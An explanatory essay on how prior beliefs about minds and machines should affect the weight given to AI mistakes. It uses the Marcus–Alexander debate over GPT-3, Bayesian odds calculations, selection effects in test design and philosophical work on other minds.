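# How prior beliefs about intelligence should shape the judgement of AI failures

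## The dispute over what an AI's mistakes show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes fail at tasks that almost any adult finds trivial, but may do well at tasks that most adults find hard. Critics and defenders of AI have long argued over what these failures reveal. The answer depends partly on the failure and partly on what the person judging it already believed about minds and machines, so two informed people can draw opposite lessons from the same mistake. A much-discussed example concerns a lawyer and a bathing suit.

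In the summer of 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI. A language model is an AI system that its developers first train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and act. GPT-3 was then close to a pure text predictor, so a tester would give it the start of a passage and read what it added. One of their passages casts the reader as a defence lawyer who is due in court and finds that the trousers of the only suit mentioned are badly stained. The lawyer also has a clean, stylish bathing suit that was a birthday present. The passage stops as the lawyer is deciding what to wear. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer decides on the bathing suit, and a bailiff escorts the lawyer into the courtroom.

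In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) listed this as a failure of social reasoning. GPT-3 had apparently treated the bathing suit as a substitute for a suit because it was described as clean, though no real lawyer would consider wearing one to court and a judge might well hold a lawyer who did in contempt.

The full test log, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), has the prompt at two settings, one that always returns the most probable text and one that allows some randomness. GPT-3 picked the bathing suit both times, so the error was not a fluke of random sampling. The second time, it added that the suit was clean and stylish and that there was no other option. However, Marcus and Davis had designed their prompts to be difficult, and had thrown out any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled sensibly. They counted 71 successes,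 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs and called these totals "essentially meaningless". The log shows that such failures were easy to find, but not how often an ordinary user would have met one.

GPT-3 chose the bathing suit while continuing an unfinished story, which could go in any direction, though people often remember the choice as advice on what a lawyer should wear. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to the developers of language models, gave the same opening to 15 people. By its count, seven put the lawyer in trousers, six chose the bathing suit and two avoided the choice. The exercise was informal, and several of the six were plainly joking, including one who gave distracting the jury from the evidence as the reason. A joke like that depends on knowing that the outfit is wrong, and nothing in GPT-3's text suggests such knowledge. Still, the result somewhat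 weakens the example, because it shows that someone can choose the bathing suit while knowing perfectly well how courts work.

### Marcus and Alexander, June 2022

Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 made mistakes because it had learned how words go with other words but nothing about the things the words stand for. In their view, it lacked what is now usually called a world model, an internal representation of how things are and work, from which answers can be derived. Someone with a world model of courtrooms can work out that a judge will object to swimwear without having read about such a case.

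Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander used Marcus's examples to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) defends his prediction that DALL-E, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from written descriptions, would stop making silly mistakes after a little more research. He had agreed to bet a reader on it. As evidence that such mistakes go away, he put Marcus's old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and found that it got most of them right. He thought he saw a cycle in which a critic finds a trivial task that a new system fails, declares that the task needs true intelligence, and has to look for a slightly harder one when a bigger system of the same sort comes out. He added that none of this proved Marcus wrong.

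The newer GPT-3 still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit, but it now wrote that this would not normally be proper court attire and explained how the lawyer might persuade the court to accept it. Alexander gave the answer half-credit. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, got a very similar answer, which also suggested that a court might relax its rules in hot weather, and marked it a failure. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether GPT-3 had failed at all, before they considered what a failure would show.

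In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but denied that this addressed the underlying problem. He argued that newer models scored better because they had seen more text, which helps a pattern-matcher, and that there had been "zero qualitative change". On this view, a system can keep scoring higher by imitating better while still lacking a world model, and the symptom of that lack is that a determined tester can always break the system again. Marcus offered to bet that, if GPT-4 was the same architecture with more data, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of being given unrestricted access to it.

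Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to win it, but he disputed the inference. He doubted that people have a separate faculty for modelling the world that GPT-3 lacked. He suspected that brains start by predicting patterns, and that with enough size, experience and concentration some of those patterns become what we call reasoning. To make this plausible, he cited mistakes made by a five-year-old and by Soviet peasants. If he is right, the bathing-suit mistake is roughly what one should expect from a weaker version of the same kind of mind. This is a form of the scaling hypothesis, the view that systems of the present general kind gain missing abilities as their size, data and computation increase. Alexander thought the chance that it was true was close to 50%, and he was puzzled that Marcus seemed to think GPT-3's failures had counted heavily against the hypothesis.

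In his second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus denied that he had claimed proof. He said he was weighing evidence, and that the failures remaining after the scaling hypothesis had received a better-funded trial than almost any project in history were a reason to look seriously at alternatives. He also rejected the comparison with human error. People are bad at arithmetic, he argued, but nobody could claim to have built a general intelligence by building a machine that gets sums wrong. This is a fair point about what a general AI should be able to do, but it doesn't fully answer Alexander. He was asking whether such an error reveals a missing faculty, and whether creatures with that faculty make the same error matters a lot to that question.

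The exchange tended to conflate the claim that GPT-3, in 2020, had no adequate grasp of how courts work with the claim that no system of the same kind ever would, however large. GPT-3's answer that the lawyer would wear a bathing suit to court is fairly direct evidence about the first claim. It is evidence about the second only when combined with a belief about whether such a grasp comes gradually with scale or needs some component that these systems lack. Marcus and Alexander disagreed about that before either of them saw the example.

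Language models several generations newer have replaced GPT-3, and its mistakes are not evidence about what they can do. But the dispute over what an AI's mistakes show has continued. Marcus (2025) was still arguing in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce general intelligence. Alexander was still answering him and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 as its example of a language model.

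### Credence, prior and likelihood

Alexander's *Open Thread 228* lists the probabilities that he and Marcus had given by the end of their 2022 exchange. Alexander gave a 40% chance that general AI would arrive without any paradigm shift, meaning a change in the basic approach, and Marcus gave 10%. Alexander gave a 66% chance that it would arrive without something that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and Marcus gave 20%.

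Numbers like these are credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that a claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.4 is the same as 40%.

Suppose you ring a friend's doorbell and nobody answers. Before ringing, you had some credence that she was at home, perhaps a high one, because she usually works from home on Tuesdays. That is your prior, the credence you hold before you see a given piece of evidence. The evidence here is the silence, so you compare how probable silence would be if she were at home with how probable it would be if she were out. Each of these is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Silence is almost certain if she is out, and less probable but still quite possible if she is in, since she might be in the shower. Your credence that she is at home should therefore fall. Changing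 a credence in response to evidence in this way is called updating.

People easily confuse a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, with a credence in the hypothesis. Silence is almost certain if your friend is out, but silence alone doesn't make it almost certain that she is out, because your confidence should also depend on how likely you thought she was to be out beforehand.

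A second person on the doorstep may reach a different conclusion about whether she is home for either of two reasons. He may have started from a different prior because he had heard that she was travelling this week. Or he may agree with you about her habits but disagree about the likelihoods because he knows that her bell is broken. He would then expect silence whether she was in or out, so it should barely change his opinion.

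Marcus and Alexander disagreed about both the priors and the likelihoods. Marcus already had a view of what machines like GPT-3 would lack. He had set it out in *Rebooting AI*, a book he wrote with Davis, which went to press before either of them had heard of GPT-2. Alexander had watched systems improve for years and expected them to keep improving. Marcus also thought blunders like the bathing suit were much more likely if the whole approach was a dead end. Alexander thought a small system built on the right approach would make them too, so for him the bathing suit was little evidence either way. Their final percentages combine these two disagreements, and one can't tell from the percentages alone how much each contributed.

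### Competence and performance

In linguistics, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on particular occasions. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist who treated every slip as a gap in the speaker's knowledge would give a very inaccurate account of English.

Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance well beyond language, and the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply it to AI in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They start from a version they credit to Firestone (2020), in which competence is the internal knowledge behind a capacity and performance is the behaviour we can observe. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. An examiner who sees only the marks will misjudge both a student who passes by cheating without knowing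 the material and one who knows it but panics and fails.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using "knowledge", a word for people that might beg the question when applied to a machine. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, measured against some standard of success. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under good conditions. They also complain that researchers tend to apply the distinction to language models in one direction only. When a model passes a test, people are quick to suspect that it lacks the competence, like a student who cheated, but when it fails, they rarely consider that it may have the competence, like a student who panicked.

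In another of their 2020 prompts, Marcus and Davis had a thirsty person drink cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the drinker was dead. When they reworded the passage as a question with two options, dangerous or safe, GPT-3 correctly picked safe. Marcus and Davis expected an optimist to conclude that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and that the first wording had got in its way. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That seems to me a very good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about which drinks are safe. It is a weaker argument that GPT-3 lacked the competence, since the marks of a student who panics in exams are also hard to predict. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that GPT-3 had the competence, because random guessing between two options would be right half the time.

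The examples of grape juice and court dress matter in this dispute as evidence about intelligence, which here means the ability to do many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, without separate training for each. Marcus and Davis meant something close to this by artificial general intelligence, but they also wanted the machine to reason in a manner similar to humans. Millière and Rathkopf drop that condition. They would count a system that had learned a general method of addition as competent at addition even if no human adds that way. Intelligence in this sense is separate from consciousness. A machine could perhaps have wide and flexible abilities without having any experiences, and whether GPT-3 knew how lawyers dress is not evidence of whether it felt anything.

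## How much one failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of an update. It is easiest to apply to odds, which compare the credence that a claim is true with the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, because 0.75 is three times 0.25. Updating then takes a single multiplication:

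odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence in the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, however striking the evidence looks.

### The same mistake from a person and a machine

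Suppose an examiner tests whether a candidate can tell what to wear on an ordinary occasion, with one question like the one about the lawyer and the bathing suit. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that a candidate who has the ability answers wrongly with probability 0.2, perhaps through haste or as a joke, and one who lacks it does so with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio of a wrong answer is then 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one quarter.

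If the candidate is an adult, the examiner might start with a credence of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, since nearly every adult can do this. A wrong answer cuts the odds to 24.75 to 1, a credence of about 0.96. If the candidate is an unfamiliar machine, the examiner might start at 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. The same wrong answer cuts the odds to 0.75 to 7, a credence of about 0.10.

So the examiner decides that the adult slipped and that the machine probably can't do it, although both gave the same answer. This isn't a double standard, because both wrong answers had the same weight and the verdicts differed only because the priors did. The calculation can't establish whether 0.30 was a sensible prior for the machine. Enough failures will also outweigh a strong prior. Four wrong answers to four independent questions would lower the probability that the adult can do it to about 0.28, slightly below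 the machine's prior.

A failure is weaker evidence against the machine when competent minds often fail too. If they fail half the time, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 0.625, and the probability that the machine is competent falls only to about 0.21. Harsh marking can make competent minds fail this often. In one of the 2020 prompts, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. A perfectly competent writer might well continue such a silly story the same way, so a failure under this marking is weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems.

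For one question, there is a rough measurement of how often people fail. A puzzle that spread online early in 2026 asks whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 28.5% of 10,000 people chose walking when they could only press one of two buttons. Presumably almost all of them know that a car wash can't clean a car that is still at home. The test comes from Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Some respondents may have clicked without reading, but competent people do sometimes fail through carelessness, so those answers belong in the figure.

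The other half of the ratio is harder to estimate because it depends on how a machine without the ability picks an answer. If it guesses between the two buttons, it fails half the time. Together with the human figure, that gives a ratio of 0.57, so a failure lowers the probability that the machine has the ability from 0.30 to about 0.20. If it follows the rule of thumb that people should walk short distances, it fails every time, and a failure lowers the probability to about 0.11.

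### Repeated failures

Multiplying by a quarter for each wrong answer is correct only if the answers are independent, meaning that once we know whether the ability is there, one wrong answer doesn't make the next more likely. Answers to the same prompt usually aren't independent.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a version of the car-wash question to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times, and it was wrong every time. Anyone who treated these as 20 independent failures would put the probability that the model had the ability below one in a trillion. When Jo then had the model set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right in 17 of 20 trials. The study is small and concerns a single puzzle, but it shows that the original 20 failures were closer to one independent failure than to 20.

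Repeated failures are even weaker evidence when a tester turns off the randomness in a model's output. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that a critic can then pick a prompt to which GPT-3's default continuation is wrong, and get the same wrong answer every time. The same model might nearly always be right if the tester drew several answers and ranked them.

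A single run can mislead too. In Opper's test, 11 of 53 models answered correctly when asked once, but only five did so in all ten further runs. GLM-4.7 failed the single run and then passed six of the ten, while Sonar passed the single run and then failed all ten. GPT-5 passed seven of the ten, which is close to the human rate.

We can learn more from failures on different questions, though they may also show that the assumed failure rate was wrong. In *Tests of Awkward Questions*, Davis (2023) gave a later GPT-3 model six stories in which, in his view, nobody asked an awkward question. GPT-3 judged the question awkward in five of them. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had put the rate of such errors at 0.2, and Davis calculated that at this rate the probability of five or more errors in six was below 0.002. He concluded only that his stories presumably differed systematically from Kosinski's.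 He was right to be cautious, because a failure rate measured on one set of questions may not hold on another.

### Why successes have to count

The examiner also needs to decide how much a right answer would count. A candidate with the ability answers correctly with probability 0.8 and a candidate without it with probability 0.2, so a right answer multiplies the odds of having the ability by 4. The machine's odds would rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a credence of about 0.63.

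| Candidate | Prior | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| Machine | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Machine, if competent minds fail half the time | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The examiner's credence after the test, averaged over the possible results, always equals the prior. Before the machine answers, the examiner should expect a failure with probability 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.62, and a success with probability 0.38. The credence would fall to 0.097 after a failure and rise to 0.632 after a success, so the average is 0.62 × 0.097 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.30. If the examiner expected the test to lower the credence on average, it would make sense to lower it now, without running the test.

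Both sides of the GPT-3 dispute have sometimes broken this rule. A critic may dismiss a correct answer because a mere pattern-matcher would have given it too. But if systems with and without the ability are equally likely to pass a test, they are also equally likely to fail it, so a failure isn't evidence either. Some defenders of GPT-3 held that a good sample of its text can prove that it knows something, while a bad sample can never prove that it doesn't. That may be true, but a bad sample is still evidence, because if a good answer raises the credence that GPT-3 knows something, a bad one has to lower it.

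A failure can, however, lower a belief by much more than a success raises it. Suppose that competent minds make a certain blunder with probability 0.01, and that a good imitator makes it with probability 0.1. A blunder then lowers the probability that the machine has a competent mind from 0.30 to 0.04, while a correct answer raises it only to 0.32. Marcus needs an assumption like this to treat a few absurd mistakes as more telling than many sensible answers, and the reasoning is coherent. But anyone who reasons this way must expect the machine to answer correctly about 93% of the time, and must let the small gains accumulate. Ten independent correct answers would raise the probability from 0.30 to about 0.53. The argument also assumes that competent people make the blunder only about once in a hundred times, which is a factual claim about people.

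### Absence of evidence

In a failed test, someone looked for an ability and didn't see it. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) compares likelihoods to examine the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. His main example is fossils. If biologists find a fossil intermediate between two species, they have strong evidence that the species share an ancestor. If they search and find none, they have some evidence against a shared ancestor, but usually very little, because so few animals become fossils that the search would probably have failed anyway.

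A find can change the odds much more than an empty search. If, hypothetically, the chance of finding an intermediate is 0.01 when there was a common ancestor and 0.001 when there wasn't, a find multiplies the odds of common ancestry by ten. An empty search multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, barely below 1. So the saying is wrong as a general rule, but nearly right where finds are rare.

To judge a language model's failure, we need to know how likely the tester was to see the ability if the model had it. One prompt at one setting can easily miss it. A tester who tries many wordings, gives the model room to work through the task and still sees nothing has much better evidence that the ability is missing.

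Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this account doesn't fit the sciences of the distant past. Researchers in those fields seldom strongly expect to find the evidence, yet they still treat its absence as significant. Brewer thinks this is justified because the absence gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses related to the main one. That seems a good reason to look into a strange AI failure, but a failure can be well worth investigating even if it hardly changes anyone's credence.

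### Three hypotheses about the bathing suit

The calculation so far has concerned a single ability. People have drawn much broader conclusions from GPT-3's mistakes, and the bathing suit could bear on at least three hypotheses:

- GPT-3 lacks this particular skill, and can't tell what people may wear in court.
- GPT-3 lacks any general world model.
- No system of GPT-3's kind could ever acquire a general world model.

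The mistake is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 lacked the skill, because the prompt called for it. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 had no general world model, because a system could have a decent model of the world without knowing court customs. If a system with a general world model would fail this sort of question with probability 0.4, and one without it with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is one half. A credence of 0.30 that GPT-3 has such a model would then fall to about 0.18, whereas the examiner's credence in the narrow skill fell to 0.10.

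The claim that no such system could acquire a world model implies that GPT-3 has none, so it can't be more probable than the claim about GPT-3 alone. It also predicts that GPT-3 will reason badly, which its opponents should have expected too. Alexander compared the models by their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-2 had roughly 1 billion and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion, and he guessed 100 trillion for the human brain, a figure he called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, so a believer in scaling should have expected it to reason badly. The essay *scaling hypothesis* likewise cites decades-old estimates that computers would not be powerful enough for the first sub-human systems until the 2020s.

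Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in the scaling hypothesis, about what Alexander reported. Suppose also that a system as small as GPT-3 would fail some simple question within an afternoon's testing with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true, and with certainty if it is false. Finding such a failure lowers the credence only from 0.50 to 0.49, because the failure was almost as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

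Marcus's point that scaling had already been tried with lavish funding is a good argument against anyone who expected the resources spent so far to be enough, but a weak one against Alexander, who expected that far larger systems would be needed.

On the other hand, a believer in scaling can't dismiss every failure by saying that the system was still too small. If no failure can lower their credence in the scaling hypothesis, then no success can raise it, because expected updates must balance. Alexander did commit to a date, giving a 66% chance that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible test. Failures count for more as systems approach the size at which they should be rare if the hypothesis is true. If a large future system would fail a test with probability 0.3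 under the scaling hypothesis and 0.9 otherwise, one failure lowers the credence from 0.50 to 0.25, and one success raises it from 0.50 to about 0.88.

### How testers choose their examples

Sober also discusses a fishing example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone nets fish from a lake and finds that all of them are large. Once we learn that the holes in the net let small fish escape, the catch is no longer evidence that the lake holds only large fish. That net would catch only large fish whatever lived in the lake, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

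Marcus and Davis selected for failures when they dropped the prompts that AI Dungeon, a game powered by GPT-3, handled well. If the game and plain GPT-3 had behaved identically, their list would have contained only failures, whether GPT-3 failed most such questions or hardly any. The two clearly differed, since GPT-3 passed many of the tests, but a listed failure still deserves less weight than a failure on a prompt picked at random.

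To see how much less, suppose that GPT-3 repeats the game's result half the time and answers independently the other half. The game failed every listed prompt. A GPT-3 with the ability would fail a listed prompt with probability 0.6, because it repeats the failure half the time and fails a fifth of the rest. A GPT-3 without the ability would fail with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.67 instead of 0.25, and a prior of 0.30 falls to 0.22 instead of 0.10. A success on the same prompt still has a likelihood ratio of 4, because selecting prompts that the game failed halves the chance of success in both cases.

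Marcus and Davis also kept no record of the prompts they dropped, which may be the greater loss. If a tester publishes one failure and it came on the first attempt, the probability that the machine is intelligent should fall from 0.30 to 0.10. If it came on the fifth attempt, after four unreported successes on independent questions, the five results together have a likelihood ratio of 64, and the probability should rise to about 0.96. A reader who sees only the failure can't tell which case it is.

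In fairness, Marcus and Davis disclosed the selection in their log and urged researchers not to use the list to measure progress. OpenAI had also repeatedly put off their requests for access, so they had to rely on a colleague to run a small number of examples. They still reported in their article that major problems were evident in every domain they tested. The selection doesn't undermine the claim that such problems existed, because one example is enough to show that GPT-3 can make a given mistake. However, it makes the examples unreliable evidence of how often GPT-3 made such mistakes, or whether it had the underlying ability at all.

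Two years later, Alexander made the opposite selection by re-testing six prompts that GPT-3 had failed. The newer version got four right, one wrong and one partly right. Because he tested only prompts that GPT-3 had already failed, he couldn't see whether the new version did worse on others. Davis and Marcus then ran the whole set, 80 examples at one setting, and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. Some answers had got worse. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

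Chance alone can produce a recovery like the one Alexander saw. Suppose both versions get any prompt right half the time at random, so nothing has improved. A tester who collects six of the old version's failures and tries them on the new one should expect three right answers, and will get four or more about 34% of the time. If the new version's success rate had risen to 70%, the tester would get four or more about 74% of the time. Such a result therefore favours improvement by only about two to one. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so chance probably had less effect on Alexander's six. His result does support his narrower claim that particular silly mistakes tend to go away.

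The re-run by Davis and Marcus isn't conclusive either. Chance could easily produce a rise of five percentage points on 80 examples, and they did find that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler errors. In the same month, Davis (2022) published another list, in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, that he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He added that he had left out about ten correct answers to one story and some puzzles of a type on which he was confident GPT-3 would do well. These details let readers at least begin to correct for the selection.

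Some researchers now deliberately select test questions that models get wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,145 questions that each hide an impossible plan, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, among distracting numbers. A strong model tried each draft. If it failed, the question could go into the set, and if it spotted the trap too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of questions, and eight scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues state that the set exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. A model could therefore score poorly on it and still seldom make such mistakes for ordinary users.

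### Underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) explains why nobody should judge a model's ability by its score on a test built from the mistakes of that model or a similar one. If a system makes any mistakes at all, a tester can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Similar systems will also score very badly, whatever their ability. A tester could even do this to a careful human. People who label language data often disagree over matters of judgement, so the test could consist of the cases in which the other labellers outvoted that person.

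Bowman uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that make the best current systems look much less capable than they are. He attributes it to old results as well as trick questions. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that automatically altered passages could make reading-comprehension systems give wrong answers without misleading people. On one version of their test, the best system they studied scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference and found that none of them studied a model released after summer 2019.

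He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. The first two details help a reader see which hypothesis the failure bears on and whether both sides had predicted it. Knowing that the test was a trick changes the likelihoods in the odds calculation.

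Bowman accepts that hype does real harm, and that people have reason to distrust impressive scores because disappointment has so often followed them. But he doubts that exaggerating failures is a safe remedy. A company that finds that a system works well for it has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and it may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is harming someone. He also thinks society will prepare badly for more capable systems if it underrates the present ones.

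His rule covers only failures. He justifies this by arguing that researchers are likely to retest new AI systems on what the previous generation got right, but seldom on what it got wrong, so people can keep citing a failure long after it has stopped being true.

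## Where the starting belief about a machine comes from

The examiner's prior of 0.99 for an adult is easy to defend, but the 0.30 for an unfamiliar machine was only an illustration. Researchers who argue about AI would choose much lower or much higher numbers, mostly because of their views on what minds are like and how they develop.

### Why people credit each other with minds

In philosophy, the problem of other minds is the question of how anyone knows that other people think and feel. The examiner is asking about abilities, not feelings, but the standard answers to the problem show what we rely on when we judge a stranger, and so what we lack when we judge a machine.

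One answer is the argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* gives John Stuart Mill's 1865 version, which uses both bodies and behaviour to infer that other people have feelings. Other people have bodies like mine, and I know that in my own case such a body comes before feelings. They also act in ways that I know feelings cause in me. A language model shares some of this behaviour but has no such body.

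How much the missing body matters depends on which similarity supports the conclusion that something else has a mind. The philosopher Alec Hyslop thinks similar behaviour can't support it, because the same behaviour may have a different cause. He argues instead that since my brain states cause my mental states, similar brain states in you should cause similar mental states. If he's right, a chatbot's fluent conversation doesn't support the analogy, because the similarity has to be in whatever produces the conversation.

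Critics of the analogy have long complained that it generalises from a single case, and many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation. On this view, physicists believe in electrons because nothing else explains their observations as well, and I believe in your mind for the same reason. Robert Pargetter considered some alternatives, such as God working other people like puppets, or mental states causing behaviour only in me. These are so far-fetched that other minds are easily the better explanation. The argument doesn't require others to have bodies like mine, so it can extend to animals very unlike us and, in principle, to machines.

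Developers train a language model on a vast amount of human writing to produce more text like it. This training might explain why the model's text sounds thoughtful even if it understands nothing, and we have no such alternative explanation for why our neighbours sound thoughtful. Understanding could still turn out to be the better explanation, since imitating people well enough may require it, but someone would have to find cases in which the two explanations predict different text.

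Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, distinguishes two ways I might infer your state of mind. I can infer it from your behaviour alone, or I can notice that I am usually in some mental state when I act in a certain way and assume that the same is true of you. The second inference needs some reason to think that we are alike. Common ancestry and a broadly similar childhood are good reasons for another person, but a language model has neither.

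A machine's lack of a body like ours removes one reason for a high prior, but it doesn't justify a prior close to zero. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) accepts that shared biology supports our belief in other people's inner lives, but argues that the support comes from particular features, such as neural complexity and behaviour, rather than from biology itself. The claim that only living things could have inner lives is a large metaphysical one and needs an argument. The equivalent claim about abilities looks even weaker, since a pocket calculator can add.

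*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and recommends crediting language models with minds unless there is a defeater, meaning a specific reason not to. It draws on Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation. If a long correspondence would convince us that a pen-friend had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view just because the pen-friend turned out to be a machine. This seems right if all else is equal. But the machine learned to write from billions of pages by people with minds, and a critic like Marcus would call this a defeater.

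### A presumption against the machine

The psychologist Tomer Ullman recommends nearly the opposite default. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 failed after small changes to standard test stories for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. Ullman argues that researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model lacks this ability, rather than treat its presence and absence as equally likely. People see faces in clouds and ascribe mental states to the wind, and he fears that they will make the same mistake with language models.

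The mistake is likely to be worse with language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Descartes's view that the appropriate use of words in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could manage it. Until recently none could, so people had little chance to learn that fluent text might come from something that doesn't think.

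However, a tendency to see minds everywhere is mainly a reason to distrust the impression of a mind. Suppose that a fluent system gives people this impression with probability 0.95 if it has a mind and 0.90 if it doesn't. The impression should then raise a credence of 0.30 that it has a mind only to 0.31. The tendency is a good reason not to raise the credence further, but no reason to lower it below 0.30. Ullman's advice makes more sense as a correction for people whose many charming conversations with a chatbot have already raised their credence. It has less force for someone who relies on scored answers, because the tendency doesn't affect a marking scheme.

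If the tests are good, a strong presumption also matters less than one might expect. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.05, and each right answer multiplies the odds by 4, as before. After five independent right answers the sceptic should be at 0.98, while someone who started at 0.30 should be at 0.998. A single failure would take the sceptic from 0.05 to about 0.01. The sceptic already expects failures and should therefore learn little from them, so it would be odd for a sceptic to present each new one as an important discovery.

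Ullman is also sceptical about how much a right answer shows. He points out that we can ignore a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who did so, because we know how each greeting was produced. He applies this to models that may one day pass every test of theory of mind. A researcher could still trust the tests for children but not for models, since children learn from far less input and probably have a different structure. Passing the tests would do little to convince this researcher that a model has theory of mind, but evidence about how the model gets its answers could. Ullman believes that any human mental ability could in principle exist in silicon, and he doubts only that theory of mind will emerge on its own from more text.

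Animal psychologists have argued about a similar presumption for over a century. In 1894 the British researcher Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His dog, for example, learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head, after first doing so by accident. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches.

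Many scientists treat Morgan's canon as a preference for the simplest explanation, but simplicity is hard to define. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of chimpanzees, which can learn by association. In one sense, it is simpler to suppose that they can't also reason about causes. But people can, and chimpanzees are close relatives, so crediting them with the ability may require assuming fewer evolutionary changes. Morgan himself warned that the simplicity of an explanation doesn't make it true.

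In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) trace Morgan's argument to the assumptions that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if a lower faculty already accounts for everything an animal does, there is little reason to think a higher one evolved.

Neither assumption carries over well to language models. They have no evolutionary history of this kind, though training does tend to keep whatever helps a model predict text, and an understanding of the world might help a great deal. It's also far from clear that a model with a higher ability must have the lower ones, since models that write passable essays have failed questions that a child could answer. The encyclopedia also describes a narrower form of the canon that is more useful for machines, in which researchers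 first rule out explanations based on simple abilities they already know the subject has. Language models can certainly memorise text and exploit patterns in it, so a tester who hasn't ruled out these explanations has a weak case for understanding, whatever the prior.

### Letting the tests decide

Sober would start without a presumption in either direction. Discussing animal minds in 2005, he wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", which Millière and Rathkopf quote with approval in their discussion of language models. Proper testing is the remedy for crediting animals or machines with too much or too little.

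This is good advice about what to do next, but it doesn't settle what credence to start with. A credence of 0.5 may look neutral, but it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the options are that a model has a world model or lacks one, treating them as equally likely gives each a probability of a half. If the options are memorised answers, a set of shallow rules or a world model, the world model gets only a third. The advice is more useful for choosing tests. A tester should look for questions on which the rival hypotheses predict different answers, because a few of these will bring people with quite different priors closer to agreement.

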